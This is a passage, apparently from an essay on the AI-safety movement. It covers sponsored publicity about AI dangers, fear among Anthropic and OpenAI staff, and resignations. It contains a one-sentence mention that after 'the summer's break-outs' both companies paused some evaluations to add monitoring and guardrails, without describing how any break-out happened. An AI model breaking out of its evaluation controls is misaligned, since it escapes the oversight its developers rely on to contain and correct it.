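Sponsors pay for some of this wider reach. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, has a programme that pays people to make videos and other online material about the dangers of AI. Duncan describes a residency for "AI-doom propaganda" run by one of the rationalists' most-read writers and the musician Grimes. Causes of every kind pay for publicity, and this is not sinister if the creators tell their audiences. But videos with the same sponsor are not independent opinions. They spread the concern to people who have never heard of the Extropians, with money that still comes from the old circle.

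The anxiety inside the companies is more telling. Fortune reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Prominent people had already resigned from both Anthropic and OpenAI over safety. After the summer's break-outs, both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. Hubinger shared Coxon's fear but stayed to work on the problem, while Coxon left the industry.

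A few outspoken people can't show how common the fear is among their colleagues. Still, their fear has a different basis from Yudkowsky's in the early 2000s. Coxon pointed to progress he had watched from inside the companies, while Yudkowsky was reasoning about a machine that nobody knew how to build.
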